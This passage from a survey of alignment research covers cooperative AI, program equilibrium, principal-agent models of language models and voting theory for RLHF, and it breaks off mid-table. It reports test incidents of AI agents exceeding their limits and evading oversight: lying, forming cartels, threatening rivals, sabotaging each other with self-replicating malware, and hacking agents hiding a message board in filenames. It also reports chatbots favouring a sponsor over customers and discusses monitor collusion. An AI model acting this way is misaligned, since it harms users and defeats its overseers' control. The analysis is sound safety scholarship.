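An example shows why this is hard to avoid. An AI system can give Ann and Ben 5 units of utility each, give Ann 11 and Ben nothing, or give Ben 11 and Ann nothing. Out of fairness, it ranks the equal split above both unequal ones. A fourth option is to toss a coin for the 11. Ann and Ben each expect 5.5 from the toss, so both prefer it to the equal split. But a system that obeys expected utility theory can't prefer the toss to an option it ranks above both possible results of the toss, so it has to overrule their shared preference.

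Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumption that people can always rank their options. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say that either is better, or that they are equally good. Defenders of expected utility theory warn that others can exploit such a person. She might swap the first country for the second, then pay £1,000 to swap back, and end up where she started with less money. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that she can protect herself by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already given up.

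This weakens the theorem for choices between very different goods, but not for Ann and Ben, who can rank every option. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow for such cases. They accept learned reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people will trade price against quality. They object to using one for an assistant that works across someone's whole life, where preferences change and the assistant could change them.

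Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that RLHF doesn't really learn preferences. Developers typically ask raters which answer is more helpful or truthful, not which one they personally like, so the raters are judging how well an answer meets a standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want developers to aim at such standards openly and match them to the system's role. A good assistant, for example, would admit when two options are hard to compare and leave the decision to the user.

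Under the proposal, people would still disagree about what a good assistant does, as they would about Sam's flight, and somebody would have to combine their judgements. A defender of preferences could say that this is still aggregation, but of opinions about standards instead of outcomes.

### Agreement instead of addition

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the people affected should negotiate the standards for AI systems. They draw on contractualism, a family of theories on which principles are justified if people could agree to them. In T. M. Scanlon's version, a principle is acceptable only if no one could reasonably reject it. Suppose most users would enjoy a model that can reproduce copyrighted stories. Adding up users' preferences favours building it, but the writers could reasonably object, and a contractualist might give them a veto.

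Different groups could also agree on different standards for different AI systems, so that nobody has to build one system that serves the combined preferences of humanity. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that such a system would need an impractical amount of computation to find the best outcome for everyone, and that even if it could find that outcome, it would probably be considerably less efficient than more pluralistic approaches. They also argue that no developer with a realistic chance of building the system would have an incentive to make it impartial.

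Real negotiation is too slow for an AI system to do before each action. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) starts from the fact that people also handle complicated social situations with limited resources. Resource rationality is the idea that many human shortcuts are a sensible use of limited time and thought. Combined with contractualism, it suggests that a system could usually rely on simple rules that people would agree to, such as "first come, first served" for a queue of patients. The system would only work out what the patients could agree to when the rule seemed out of place, for example because someone at the back was bleeding.

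A system that does this has to recognise when a rule no longer fits and fairly represent the people whose agreement it imagines. It may learn a shortcut from the majority that a minority would have rejected. Imagined agreement also lacks the consent that Gabriel valued in voting, since the patients never agreed to anything.

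## Game theory and the cooperative AI agenda, 2019 to 2026

Contractualists look for principles that people could agree to, but even a fair agreement can collapse if each party gains by breaking it. Game theorists have studied this problem for decades. From 2019, some AI researchers published research agendas arguing that their field should work on it too, because AI systems acting for different people would have to deal with one another. One of these agendas became the starting point of a research field with its own foundation, workshops and contests.

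### From cosmic suffering to traffic

Jesse Clifton wrote the earlier agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, in 2019. The center tries to reduce "s-risks", or risks of suffering on a cosmic scale. It believes that threats by powerful AI systems, or by people using them, may be among the largest sources of such suffering. The agenda proposes research on ways to prevent conflict between these systems, drawing on international relations, game theory and behavioural economics, among other fields.

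Political scientists use the term "commitment problem" to explain why two well-informed states might fight when both would prefer a settlement. A comment on the agenda on LessWrong, where it appeared under the Effective Altruism Foundation's name, describes a state that expects its rival to overtake it. The rival can offer generous terms today but can't bind itself to keep them once it is stronger, so the declining state may attack while it still has the advantage. Better information wouldn't help, because neither side is mistaken.

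Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) for a much wider audience. They prepared it for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and their main examples are self-driving cars and pandemics. They define cooperative AI as research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare.

They complain that AI researchers have spent too much effort on games of pure conflict such as chess, Go and two-player poker, which leave no room for cooperation because one player's gain is the other's loss. Using keywords as a rough guide, they estimate that studies of pure conflict received 10 to 15 percent of machine-learning papers' citations to multi-agent research, compared with 2 percent for economics papers. They add that pure conflict is rare among the 144 possible two-player games with two options each. This argument is weaker,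 because a count of possible games doesn't show how often each one comes up in life.

The paper sorts the skills that cooperation requires into four groups:

| Capability | What it involves | Example from driving |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Working out what others want, believe and can do | Has the pedestrian looking at her phone noticed the car? |
| Communication | Sharing information, and coping with people who might lie | Showing other drivers that the car is waiting for a parking space |
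| Commitment | Making promises that others can rely on | Promising not to take the space if the waiting car lets you past |
| Institutions | Norms, laws and other rules that shape behaviour | Setting a congestion charge |

Other researchers were already working on each of these. Economists designed auctions, social choice theorists studied voting, and computer scientists had simulated groups of interacting programs since the 1970s. Dafoe and colleagues call cooperative AI a bet that people from these areas would have useful conversations that were not happening otherwise, and insist that it is "not the union of these existing areas". The bet is hard to check because the paper doesn't identify a result that would show it had succeeded. The paper mostly borrows vocabulary and a way of organising questions, although many of the works it cites contain models and theorems.

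Dafoe and colleagues distinguish cooperative AI more clearly from AI alignment, which they describe as "vertical" because one person has authority over a machine and researchers try to make the machine's goals match her intentions. Cooperative AI is mainly "horizontal" because it involves several people whose wishes all count, and it takes those wishes as given. The distinction matters because two AI agents can each be perfectly aligned with their own user and still leave both users worse off than necessary.

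### Programs that read each other

Suppose Maya and Tom each have an AI agent that decides whether to share spare disk space with the other. In this table, Maya's payoff comes first:

| | Tom's agent shares | Tom's agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's agent shares | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Maya's agent refuses | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If Tom's agent shares, Maya's gets 5 by refusing and 3 by sharing. If Tom's agent refuses, Maya's gets 1 by refusing and 0 by sharing. Each agent does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3.

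Talking doesn't help, because a promise to share doesn't change the payoffs. If Maya's agent committed unconditionally to sharing, Tom's would refuse and take the 5. Dafoe and colleagues explain that the solution is a conditional commitment. If Maya's agent can bind itself to share if and only if Tom's does, Tom's agent gets 3 for sharing and 1 for refusing, so it shares.

People make such commitments with the help of contracts and courts, but programs have another way. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, let each player submit a program instead of choosing an action. He relied on an idea from the mathematician John von Neumann, that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Maya and Tom can therefore both submit a copy-checker, which shares if the other program's text is identical to its own and refuses if it isn't. Maya's payoffs are then:

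| Maya's program | Tom's always shares | Tom's always refuses | Tom's is a copy-checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shares | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Always refuses | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy-checker | 5 | 1 | 3 |

If Tom submits the copy-checker, Maya can get 3 only by submitting it too. Any other program differs from Tom's, so his refuses and she gets 1 at most. Tom faces the same choice, so if both submit the copy-checker, neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium. Two programs that always refuse are also in equilibrium, but against any of these three programs, the copy-checker does at least as well as "always refuse", and it does better against a copy of itself.

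This result is proven, and it requires neither goodwill nor repeated encounters. But it depends on the programs being exact copies. If Tom's programmer adds one blank space, the programs no longer match and neither cooperates. Suppose there are 100 equally natural ways to write a copy-checker, and Maya and Tom each pick one at random. Their programs match one time in 100, so each gets 1.02 on average instead of 3. Each must also trust that the other's program will run as written.

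The idea predates Tennenholtz's paper. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit it to a 1988 article by Howard. Later researchers have looked for more robust versions. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that usually simulates what the other program would do against it and then does the same. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so each has a small chance, say 5 percent, of sharing without running the simulation. The chain then ends after 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain shares, and all the others copy it.

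Two of these programs always share with each other, even if different people wrote them differently. A program that always refuses gets 5 from them in one case out of 20 and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.2, so it still does worse than it would by sharing. However, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves that programs relying on simulation can't achieve everything Tennenholtz's can unless they share a source of random numbers. The method would also be awkward for today's AI companies, since each would have to give its competitors a working copy of its model.

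### How a promise becomes a threat

Tennenholtz proved a second theorem that applies to far more than the prisoner's dilemma. Programs can support any outcome in which every player gets at least what she could secure if the others did their worst to her. For Maya and Tom, that minimum is 1, so an equal split is only one of many outcomes that programs can support.

*Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium* describes an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 70 percent of the time. The less generous player would average 3.6 and the other 2.1. Neither has a reason to leave the equilibrium, because both do better than the 1 each gets when both defect.

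Now suppose Maya can submit her program first and can't withdraw it. Her program shares 35 percent of the time if Tom's program always shares, and refuses otherwise. If Tom gives in, he gets 1.05 and Maya gets 4.3. If he resists, he gets 1. But if Tom has already locked in a similar demand, both programs refuse and both players get 1, so commitment solves the original dilemma but creates a new conflict over whose terms to accept.

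Dafoe and colleagues warn about several downsides of cooperative skills. An agent that can commit itself can make credible threats as well as credible promises. An agent that understands others also knows their weaknesses, and one that can recognise lies may be good at telling them. Cooperation can also hurt people outside the group, as when criminals build a reputation system or companies fix prices. It often depends on coercion, since people keep contracts partly because there is a penalty for breaking them. It may therefore be difficult to train agents to cooperate without also training them to coerce.

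As a partial remedy, Dafoe and colleagues suggest favouring commitments that take effect only when everyone consents, as a contract does. This would stop Maya from locking in her demand before Tom has had a say, but the two would still have to agree on how to share the gains.

### From agenda to institution

In May 2021, Dafoe, Gillian Hadfield (who co-wrote the 2018 paper on incomplete contracts) and four others made a shorter case in *Cooperative AI*, published in *Nature*. They criticized AI research for its "methodological individualism", the tendency to study agents one at a time. According to the University of Waterloo, they wanted AI researchers to work with psychologists, lawyers, historians and economists, among others.

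The comment also announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, funded with 15 million dollars from a Swiss nonprofit, the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Four of the comment's six authors became trustees, as did Clifton, who also works for the funder, now called Macroscopic Ventures. The two agendas therefore ended up supporting the same institution, although one began with extreme suffering and the other with everyday cooperation. *CLR's work on multi-agent systems*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, explains this overlap by arguing that more cooperative AI is valuable to anyone who wants to shape the long-run future. It cites another 2020 agenda with a different motive, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), on how technical research could help humanity survive.

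The foundation's early grants included $500,000 for Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, which works on the foundations of game theory for AI. The foundation also paid for PhD fellowships and summer schools.

Researchers also needed ways to measure cooperation. DeepMind built Melting Pot, a set of simulated worlds that tests how well trained agents get on with partners they have never met. This makes it a good test for the weakness of the copy-checker, which cooperates only with copies of itself. The Cooperative AI Foundation's later Concordia Contest tested language-model agents in social situations described in text.

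When the highest score wins a contest, an entrant can improve its ranking by hurting its rivals, even if this also lowers its own score a little. A contest can therefore turn a game with room for cooperation into pure conflict. The foundation addressed this problem in a July 2026 post, *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*.

In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation joined Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and a British government research agency in offering up to 10 million dollars for work on large groups of interacting agents. The foundation's call for proposals, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, cites the *Nature* comment on the benefits of such interaction and a 2025 report on the risks.

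The agenda clearly worked as a founding document. It is less clear whether the research it promoted has succeeded, because grants and events are evidence of activity, not of discoveries. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (2025), many of its research projects are unfinished and it is too early to judge their long-term effects.

### A catalogue of ways to fail

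*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the report in the funding call, is a catalogue of dangers with 44 authors. It distinguishes three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but still fail to cooperate, as when two self-driving cars swerve to the same side to avoid each other. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as with Maya's and Tom's agents. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, for example between competing sellers.

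They add seven risk factors that can lead to these failures:

| Risk factor | How it causes trouble |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents bluff or deceive because each knows things the others don't |
| Network effects | One agent's error spreads, or many similar agents fail together |
| Selection pressures | Competition favours agents with undesirable habits |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to each other in feedback loops |
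| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make credible promises, or they make credible threats |
| Emergent agency | A group acquires abilities or goals that no member has |
| Multi-agent security | Groups attack in new ways or expose new weak points |

The catalogue borrows terms from game theory, network science and evolutionary biology, but it isn't a theory and can't predict which failure will occur. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the factors overlap and that the list may be incomplete. The report still improves on the 2020 agenda in one respect, by treating unwanted cooperation as one of three main failures, alongside the two ways in which agents fail to cooperate when they should.

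It also argues that aligning each system will not be enough. The prisoner's dilemma proves this, because each agent does what is best for its own user, yet both users end up worse off than if the agents had cooperated.

### What language-model agents have done together

By 2026, AI companies had seen all this happen outside textbook games. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes two tests by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

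In Vending Bench Arena, AI agents run competing businesses. After Anthropic introduced training to help Claude resist hostile agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to that training combined with some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when it left both out of a later model. The comparison shows that an attempt to protect an agent from exploitation can end with the agent exploiting others, but because Anthropic removed both kinds of training, it doesn't show how much each contributed.

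In the other test, Anthropic gave several Claude agents slightly different goals in a shared body of code. For example, one agent might have to convert the code to one programming language and another agent to a different one. The agents often tried to shut each other down, and some escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware, even though their goals were ordinary and merely incompatible. Human programmers in the same position would probably have asked their boss which language to use.

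The third case was an accident. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anderson draws on a talk by OpenAI's researchers at a security conference in August 2026. The agents were supposed to work independently, but they coordinated the attack through channels that OpenAI hadn't intended them to use. One agent used filenames in a compromised software system to set up a hidden message board, and the agents began to call themselves a "swarm".

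Agents used methods others had posted, and one justified continuing the attack by noting that its peers were doing it. OpenAI cleared the board without realising what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. OpenAI believes one cause was training agents to work under other agents, which may have taught them to defer.

This is good evidence that agents can coordinate against their developer's wishes, but weaker evidence that the group corrupted its members. As Anderson points out, an agent probably wouldn't have found the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. A controlled experiment would compare agents that could read the board with otherwise identical agents that couldn't.

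Working together doesn't always make agents more capable, either. In another Anthropic experiment that Anderson reports, a coordinated group of agents found about as many security flaws as agents working separately, once the researchers adjusted for the amount of text each produced. Anderson suspects that coordination matters more in real attacks, where agents must combine several flaws before the defenders respond.

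### Could cooperation help AI systems collude against people?

If AI systems become better at cooperating, they may also become better at colluding against the people who are supposed to control them. Dafoe and colleagues saw the danger in 2020 and answered with a hypothesis that large, widely shared improvements in cooperative skill tend to benefit society overall. They offer three arguments:

1. Cooperation helps the cooperators by definition, whereas harm to outsiders is a side effect and will often be smaller.
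2. Gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone has them, just as two chess players who both train remain evenly matched. Gains in cooperative skill add up.
3. Larger cooperative groups have historically done better than small parasitic ones, from single cells that became organisms to tribes that became states.

The first argument fails for price-fixing. If two sellers stop competing and each one's payoff rises from 1 to 3, they gain 4 in total. Their customers normally lose more than that, because they pay for the sellers' gain and some also stop buying things they wanted.

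The second argument depends on the skill being widely shared. If AI systems learn to coordinate faster than the people who oversee them, those people will have no equal gain to offset the AI systems' advantage. The historical argument has a similar weakness, since larger groups often succeeded at the expense of outsiders.

Program equilibrium also raises a worry about developers using one instance of an AI model to check another's work. Two companies' programs will almost never match, but two instances of the same model are nearly identical. The theorem doesn't prove that they will collude, because they have different instructions, may not be able to inspect each other, and may have no goal that collusion would serve. But it is a good reason to follow Anderson's advice that a monitor should be a different model from the one it monitors, ideally from a different family.

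The hypothesis is plausible for cooperation among people, or among AI agents that each answer to a different person, but it offers little reassurance about AI agents that share an interest in avoiding oversight.

### Safety research or product development?

Critics can also object that the agenda improves AI capabilities more than safety. An agent that understands people, negotiates well and keeps its promises is a better product, so companies have good reason to develop these skills without charitable help. The 2020 paper also leaves out most of alignment.

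The Cooperative AI Foundation aims for "differential progress", which means funding skills that improve welfare in many settings and avoiding those that are just as useful for deception or manipulation. It also considers whether the work would happen without its funding. The policy is sensible but hard to apply, because understanding other people is as useful to a con artist as to a mediator. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that communicating through messages the other side is free to ignore might qualify, because an agent that finds the messages harmful can stop listening.

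The field's recent priorities make the objection weaker than it was in 2020. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offers funding for realistic test environments, studies of how networks of agents fail, stress tests of the systems that agents use to prove their identity and reputation, and methods for overseeing large groups of agents. Companies are also already training agents to work in teams for commercial reasons, so many of the capabilities will arrive whether or not the foundation funds anything.

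But the research has had little visible effect on how companies test their models. Hammond and colleagues complained in February 2025 that developers tested AI systems in isolation. Eighteen months later, after the attack on Hugging Face, Anderson could find only two exceptions in the safety documents that companies publish with their models: Vending Bench Arena and some basic tests for one of Anthropic's models.

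## Principal-agent models applied to language models, 2023 to 2026

Much of the dispute over agency theory in 2019 and 2020 concerned AI systems that nobody had built. By 2023, anyone could give a language model a job with a conflict of interest and see what it did. Lawyers, management scholars and economists also began to apply agency theory to AI products already on sale. They differed on who was the principal and who was the agent, and usually did not discuss the choice.

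### A shopping assistant with two masters

In *Of Models and Tin Men*, Phelps and Ranson (2023) note that about 40 contractors supplied the human judgements used to align GPT-3.5, which OpenAI then released to millions of people with different values. They think this makes some conflict between model and user unavoidable, and that retraining a model for each user is often impractical. They prefer the approach employers take, accepting that the agent has its own aims and relying on outside incentives and better information. As a first step, they tested whether such conflicts occur.

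Their prompt cast the model as an online shop's customer service chatbot. It had to act in customers' best interests but also represent Shell Oil, and the prompt described it as deeply committed to Shell's profits and sceptical about climate change. A customer with 50,000 dollars to spend asked for a vehicle, preferably electric. The shop offered a Tesla for 40,000 dollars and a petrol Porsche for 50,000. The chatbot had to buy one and explain why. The customer always learned which car it had bought, but the intended reader of the explanation differed between versions of the prompt.

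Phelps and Ranson ran each version 30 times at each of two randomness settings. Combining the settings, the chatbot bought the Porsche this often:

| Who would read the explanation | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Shell and the customer | 71% | 100% |
| Shell only | 66% | 100% |
| The customer only | 0% | 100% |
| Nobody | 5% | 88% |

The published results are missing 28 of the 120 GPT-3.5 choices in the two conditions where Shell would not read the explanation. The gap in Porsche share is too large for the missing choices to matter much, since even if all 28 were Porsches, the share in those two conditions would be only 25 percent.

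In a control version, the chatbot represented OpenAI, and the customer wanted a Nazi propaganda film but would settle for a romantic comedy. Both models rented the comedy in every recorded trial.

Letting Shell read GPT-3.5's explanation made the chatbot much less likely to look after the customer, while letting the customer read it made almost no difference. Phelps and Ranson take this sensitivity to information as a sign that transparency rules could help users. But judging by their results, a rule that made the chatbot explain itself to customers would not have got them the Tesla.

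The experiment also shows less about the models' own aims than the paper's framing implies, because the conflict came from the prompt. It is good evidence of how two models resolved contradictory instructions. Phelps and Ranson intended the description of Shell's values to stand in for values that a model acquires in training, and deliberately gave it more text than the customer's wishes. But a paragraph of role-play may affect a model quite differently from training, and the extra text may have determined which instructions the models followed. The chatbot also gained nothing from either sale, so the experiment has no counterpart to an agency rent.

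### Experiments on newer models

GPT-3.5 and the original GPT-4 are now outdated, and a direct repetition on models from 2025 or 2026 is hard to find, but some recent experiments study similar conflicts with more realistic prompts. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) reports 3,600 trials on eight models from different providers. An ordinary instruction to maximise profit shifted the models' judgements of ambiguous safety signals by 6.8 percentage points. The instruction did not tell them to ignore safety, and it warned against both needless alarms and missed risks. The effect is far smaller than Shell's, but real companies are much more likely to write a prompt like this.

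Customers may have some defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated another team's experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models. Adding about thirty tokens (word fragments) to the user's request removed the effect in every model, but it didn't work for harmful sponsored products.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines how a platform can steer customers before recommending anything, by choosing which questions its shopping assistant asks. If the sponsored laptop has the best battery, the assistant can ask about battery life and never about weight. A recommender that knows nothing about the sponsorship can faithfully use the customer's answers and still pick the wrong laptop. The test is synthetic, so it shows that this can happen but not how much real customers lose.

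Phelps and Ranson left the study of incentives to later work. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kirshner and colleagues had language models play both employer and worker in a game with costly effort. The models playing employers preferred enforceable incentive contracts to trust, and more deliberation brought the models' behavior closer to what theory predicts. The experiment doesn't settle whether the models respond to pay or reproduce descriptions of such responses from their training data.

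### What economics and the common law each offer

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) uses two theories of agency. The economic theory treats almost anyone who acts for someone else as an agent. The common law of agency, which judges have developed over centuries, covers only relationships in which both sides agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under her control. Economists consider a company's directors agents of its shareholders, but the common law doesn't.

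For Kolt, economics helps to explain why delegation goes wrong, and the law supplies principles for dealing with it. His main example is a user who tells an AI agent to make a million dollars on a retail website within a few months, starting with 100,000. A human agent with this job would have several legal duties:

- She must tell the principal about facts he would want to know, including her own breaches of duty.
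- She must stay within her authority, interpret her instructions reasonably and sometimes ask what they mean.
- She must be loyal, so she can't take secret profits, compete with the principal or use his confidential information for someone else.
- She can normally appoint a subagent only if she reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when she can't reach him.

The duty of loyalty is especially useful because the principal doesn't have to list everything he wants to forbid. The implied term that protects the vase in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example has the same advantage. Kolt suggests that designers could also presume an AI agent disloyal until it explains how its actions serve the user.

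Applying these duties to software is difficult. A duty to disclose what an agent knows is of little use while researchers can't reliably establish what an AI system knows. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard American summary of agency law, a computer program also cannot be an agent. Kolt acknowledges that he is borrowing the law's structure and vocabulary, and he does not claim that the law binds AI agents.

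He expects the usual ways of controlling agents to work badly. A bonus won't change the behavior of a program that doesn't pursue money, and a program that did pursue it would have the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. Many AI failures, such as a chatbot misstating a refund policy, also come from a lack of competence rather than a lack of effort, so incentives wouldn't correct them.

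AI agents are hard to monitor because they may act too fast, in too many places or in ways that their users can't judge. Other AI systems could do the monitoring, but they may share the same weaknesses. Kolt concedes that software is easier to monitor in some respects, since it can log every action and researchers can run experiments on it that they couldn't run on an employee. Enforcement is even harder than monitoring, because nobody can imprison or shame a program, and switching it off may be expensive if a business depends on it.

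Kolt's objection to incentives is convincing for payments offered to a finished system but weaker for rewards during training, which Agarwal and colleagues used to reduce a model's hallucinations. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) usefully treats a contract as an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it. The paper proposes measuring how strongly an agent responds instead of assuming that it does.

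Kolt also looks to legal liability for the people and companies behind AI agents, who do respond to money. Here too he departs from ordinary agency law, which bases a principal's liability on her control over the agent. Under that rule, a company could escape liability by controlling its AI agent less. Kolt would instead consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right.

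### Screening a model that someone else trained

Kaltenpoth and Müller (2025), in *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models*, take the position of an organisation that wants to use a model it didn't train. The organisation is the principal and the model is the agent. They go through the stages of adopting a model and match each to a problem from agency theory:

| Stage | What the organisation can't see | Suggested remedies |
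|---|---|---|
| Acquiring training data | Errors and biases in the data | Read its documentation and analyse samples |
| Choosing a model | What the model has learned | Compare published test results, run new tests and try to provoke bad behaviour |
| Adapting the model | How further training changes it | Reward good answers, tie answers to supplied documents and test again |
| Running the model | Bad answers in daily use | Have a second model check the outputs |

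They distinguish screening, in which the principal investigates the agent, from signalling, in which the agent provides the information. Their examples of signals include model cards, documents that describe how a developer built and tested a model. But education works as a signal in Spence's model because it costs more for less productive workers to acquire. A flattering model card for a bad model costs the same to write as an honest one for a good model, so a model card is a signal in this sense only if someone checks it.

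Kaltenpoth and Müller also compare RLHF to a manager's bonus, although training, unlike a bonus, can change the agent's goals. Their framework therefore uses the vocabulary of principal-agent models more than the theory. They assembled it from existing literature reviews and did not test it in an organisation. It is still a sensible checklist, particularly for a buyer who might otherwise skip her own tests because the developer's published results looked good.

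*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) describes the same problem for a politician choosing an AI adviser. She can look up a human adviser's record and affiliations, but she can't inspect a model's training data, and no quality ratings exist for this kind of work. The paper adds that reputational concerns won't correct a model's misalignment. The model may have no such concerns, but its developer has a reputation to lose.

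### When the developer is the agent

*Ethical AI Systems and Shared Accountability* (Yoo and Giannetti, 2024) presents a formal model in which the user is the principal and the developer is the agent. The developer chooses between high and low effort on ethical alignment. High effort costs the developer more but gives the user larger benefits on average.

If the user can observe the developer's effort, she can specify it in the contract and pay a fixed fee. If she can't, but the developer is indifferent to risk, she can do just as well by letting the developer keep the whole benefit and pay her a fixed price. Suppose careful work costs the developer 20 and produces a benefit of 100, while careless work costs 5 and produces 60. The developer needs a profit of 10 to take the job.

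| | Careful work | Careless work |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit, which the developer keeps | 100 | 60 |
| Cost of the work | 20 | 5 |
| Fixed price paid to the user | 70 | 70 |
| Developer's profit | 10 | −15 |

The developer works carefully and the user gets 70, the same amount she would get if she could observe the work and paid 30 for it.

This is the same arrangement as the taxi driver buying his cab. It suits a developer better than it suited the photo-tagging system in the 2018 paper, because a company already wants revenue without being trained to. But the developer must be able to collect the benefit. It could receive the money from a shop's extra sales, but not a patient's relief at getting honest advice, and harm to outsiders may not appear in anyone's accounts. Yoo and Giannetti adapt the proof from a standard textbook, and it would apply equally well to human agents.

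Ordinary users can't dictate such a contract anyway. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) points out that companies mostly charge by the token or by the month, which leaves it to customers to make sure they get value.

*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) studies a problem more specific to AI, in which the agent chooses which model to run and how many tokens to spend, but the client sees only the final answer. Billing by the token works poorly because it ties pay to computing effort instead of quality. The paper proposes paying the agent a share of the result's value. Suppose a correct answer is worth 100 and a wrong one nothing. A cheap model costs 1 to run and is right 60 percent of the time, and a strong one costs 4 and is right 90 percent of the time. For a fixed fee, the agent would always run the cheap model. With a share of $\alpha$, it earns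 on average $60\alpha - 1$ from the cheap model and $90\alpha - 4$ from the strong one, so it prefers the strong model once its share exceeds 10 percent.

The paper fitted its model to six pairs of freely downloadable language models. When simple learning programs played the client and the agent, they settled close to the predicted contracts. The tests used mathematics and other exam-style questions, whose answers are easy to check. Paying for a share of an answer's value is harder when the client can't judge the answer, as with a lawyer's advice.

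### Who works for whom?

Phelps and Ranson's introduction makes the user the principal, but the labels in their experiment give that role to Shell. Kolt leaves open whether an AI agent should serve its user, its developer or a wider public. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* is unusually explicit that its agent is the language model, and contrasts this with work by Saig and colleagues in which the agent is the company that runs the model. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), a firm's owner is the principal, and the AI agent diverts computing capacity to an unauthorised task. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) extends principal-agent vocabulary to scheming by AI agents.

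The choice affects how people should respond to a bad result. Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant for a washing machine that is cheap to run, and it buys her one that wastes electricity and earns the shop a large profit.

| Principal | Agent | What may have happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Model | The model misjudged running costs | Better screening and monitoring, or a different model |
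| Customer | Shop | The shop told the model to favour profitable machines | Duties of loyalty and disclosure, with fines for the shop |
| Shop | Model's provider | The provider secretly ran a cheaper model than the shop ordered | Audits, or payment by results |

A few tests would help tell these apart. If the same model chooses an efficient machine without the shop's instructions, the shop is probably responsible. If the model still chooses badly, the shop can run the model it ordered on another provider's computers and compare the answers.

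Choosing the wrong principal-agent pair can make the problem worse. If the shop gave the instruction, screening will find nothing wrong with the model, because it did what the shop wanted. Training could make the model follow the shop more reliably, just as GPT-4 served Shell more faithfully than GPT-3.5 did, but that would hurt customers further. Paying the provider a share of the shop's profits would give the provider a reason to help steer customers too.

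## Voting theory applied to human feedback, 2017 to 2026

Even after a developer identifies the principal, that principal may be several million people who disagree. RLHF turns their conflicting comparisons into one score per answer, so it resolves their disagreements in some way, whether or not the developer thinks of this as voting. Social choice theorists have proved many results about combining preferences, and several apply to RLHF with little change.

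In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared online in 2017 and in print in 2020, Seth Baum asked whose views should count. Designers can't settle this question by a vote, because somebody has to decide who may take part before anyone can vote.

The question became practical when companies began training chatbots on comparisons by paid annotators. Researchers met in Berkeley in December 2023 to discuss it. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) drew on those discussions in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. They want developers to decide openly who judges a model's outputs, which criteria the judges use, how to combine the judgments, and how those judgments relate to what people actually want.

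Developers had mostly recruited annotators through online labour platforms. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing a panel that resembles the affected population, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or letting people elect representatives. Small children and animals might need someone to speak for them. The form of the feedback also matters. If annotators sorted answers alphabetically, a developer could train on the result but would learn nothing about what the annotators value. Training a model on written principles doesn't avoid these choices, because somebody has to pick the principles, and some laboratories have experimented with asking the public.

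This paper takes questions from social choice theory and doesn't recommend a particular voting rule. The theorems came from other researchers, many of whom were already working on this topic. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) list nine other papers on social choice and RLHF that came out during the eight months they spent on theirs.

### Arrow's theorem

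In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that no voting method can have every property people would want. Suppose each person ranks at least three options. Arrow looked for a method that meets four conditions:

1. It works for any rankings that people might submit.
2. It produces a group ranking of all the options, with no cycles.
3. If everybody prefers X to Y, it ranks X above Y.
4. Whether it ranks X above Y depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of Z.

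The only methods that meet all four are dictatorships, which copy one person's ranking and ignore everyone else's. The usual way out, as Conitzer and colleagues explain, is to relax the fourth condition. That leaves many methods, and they can disagree completely. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
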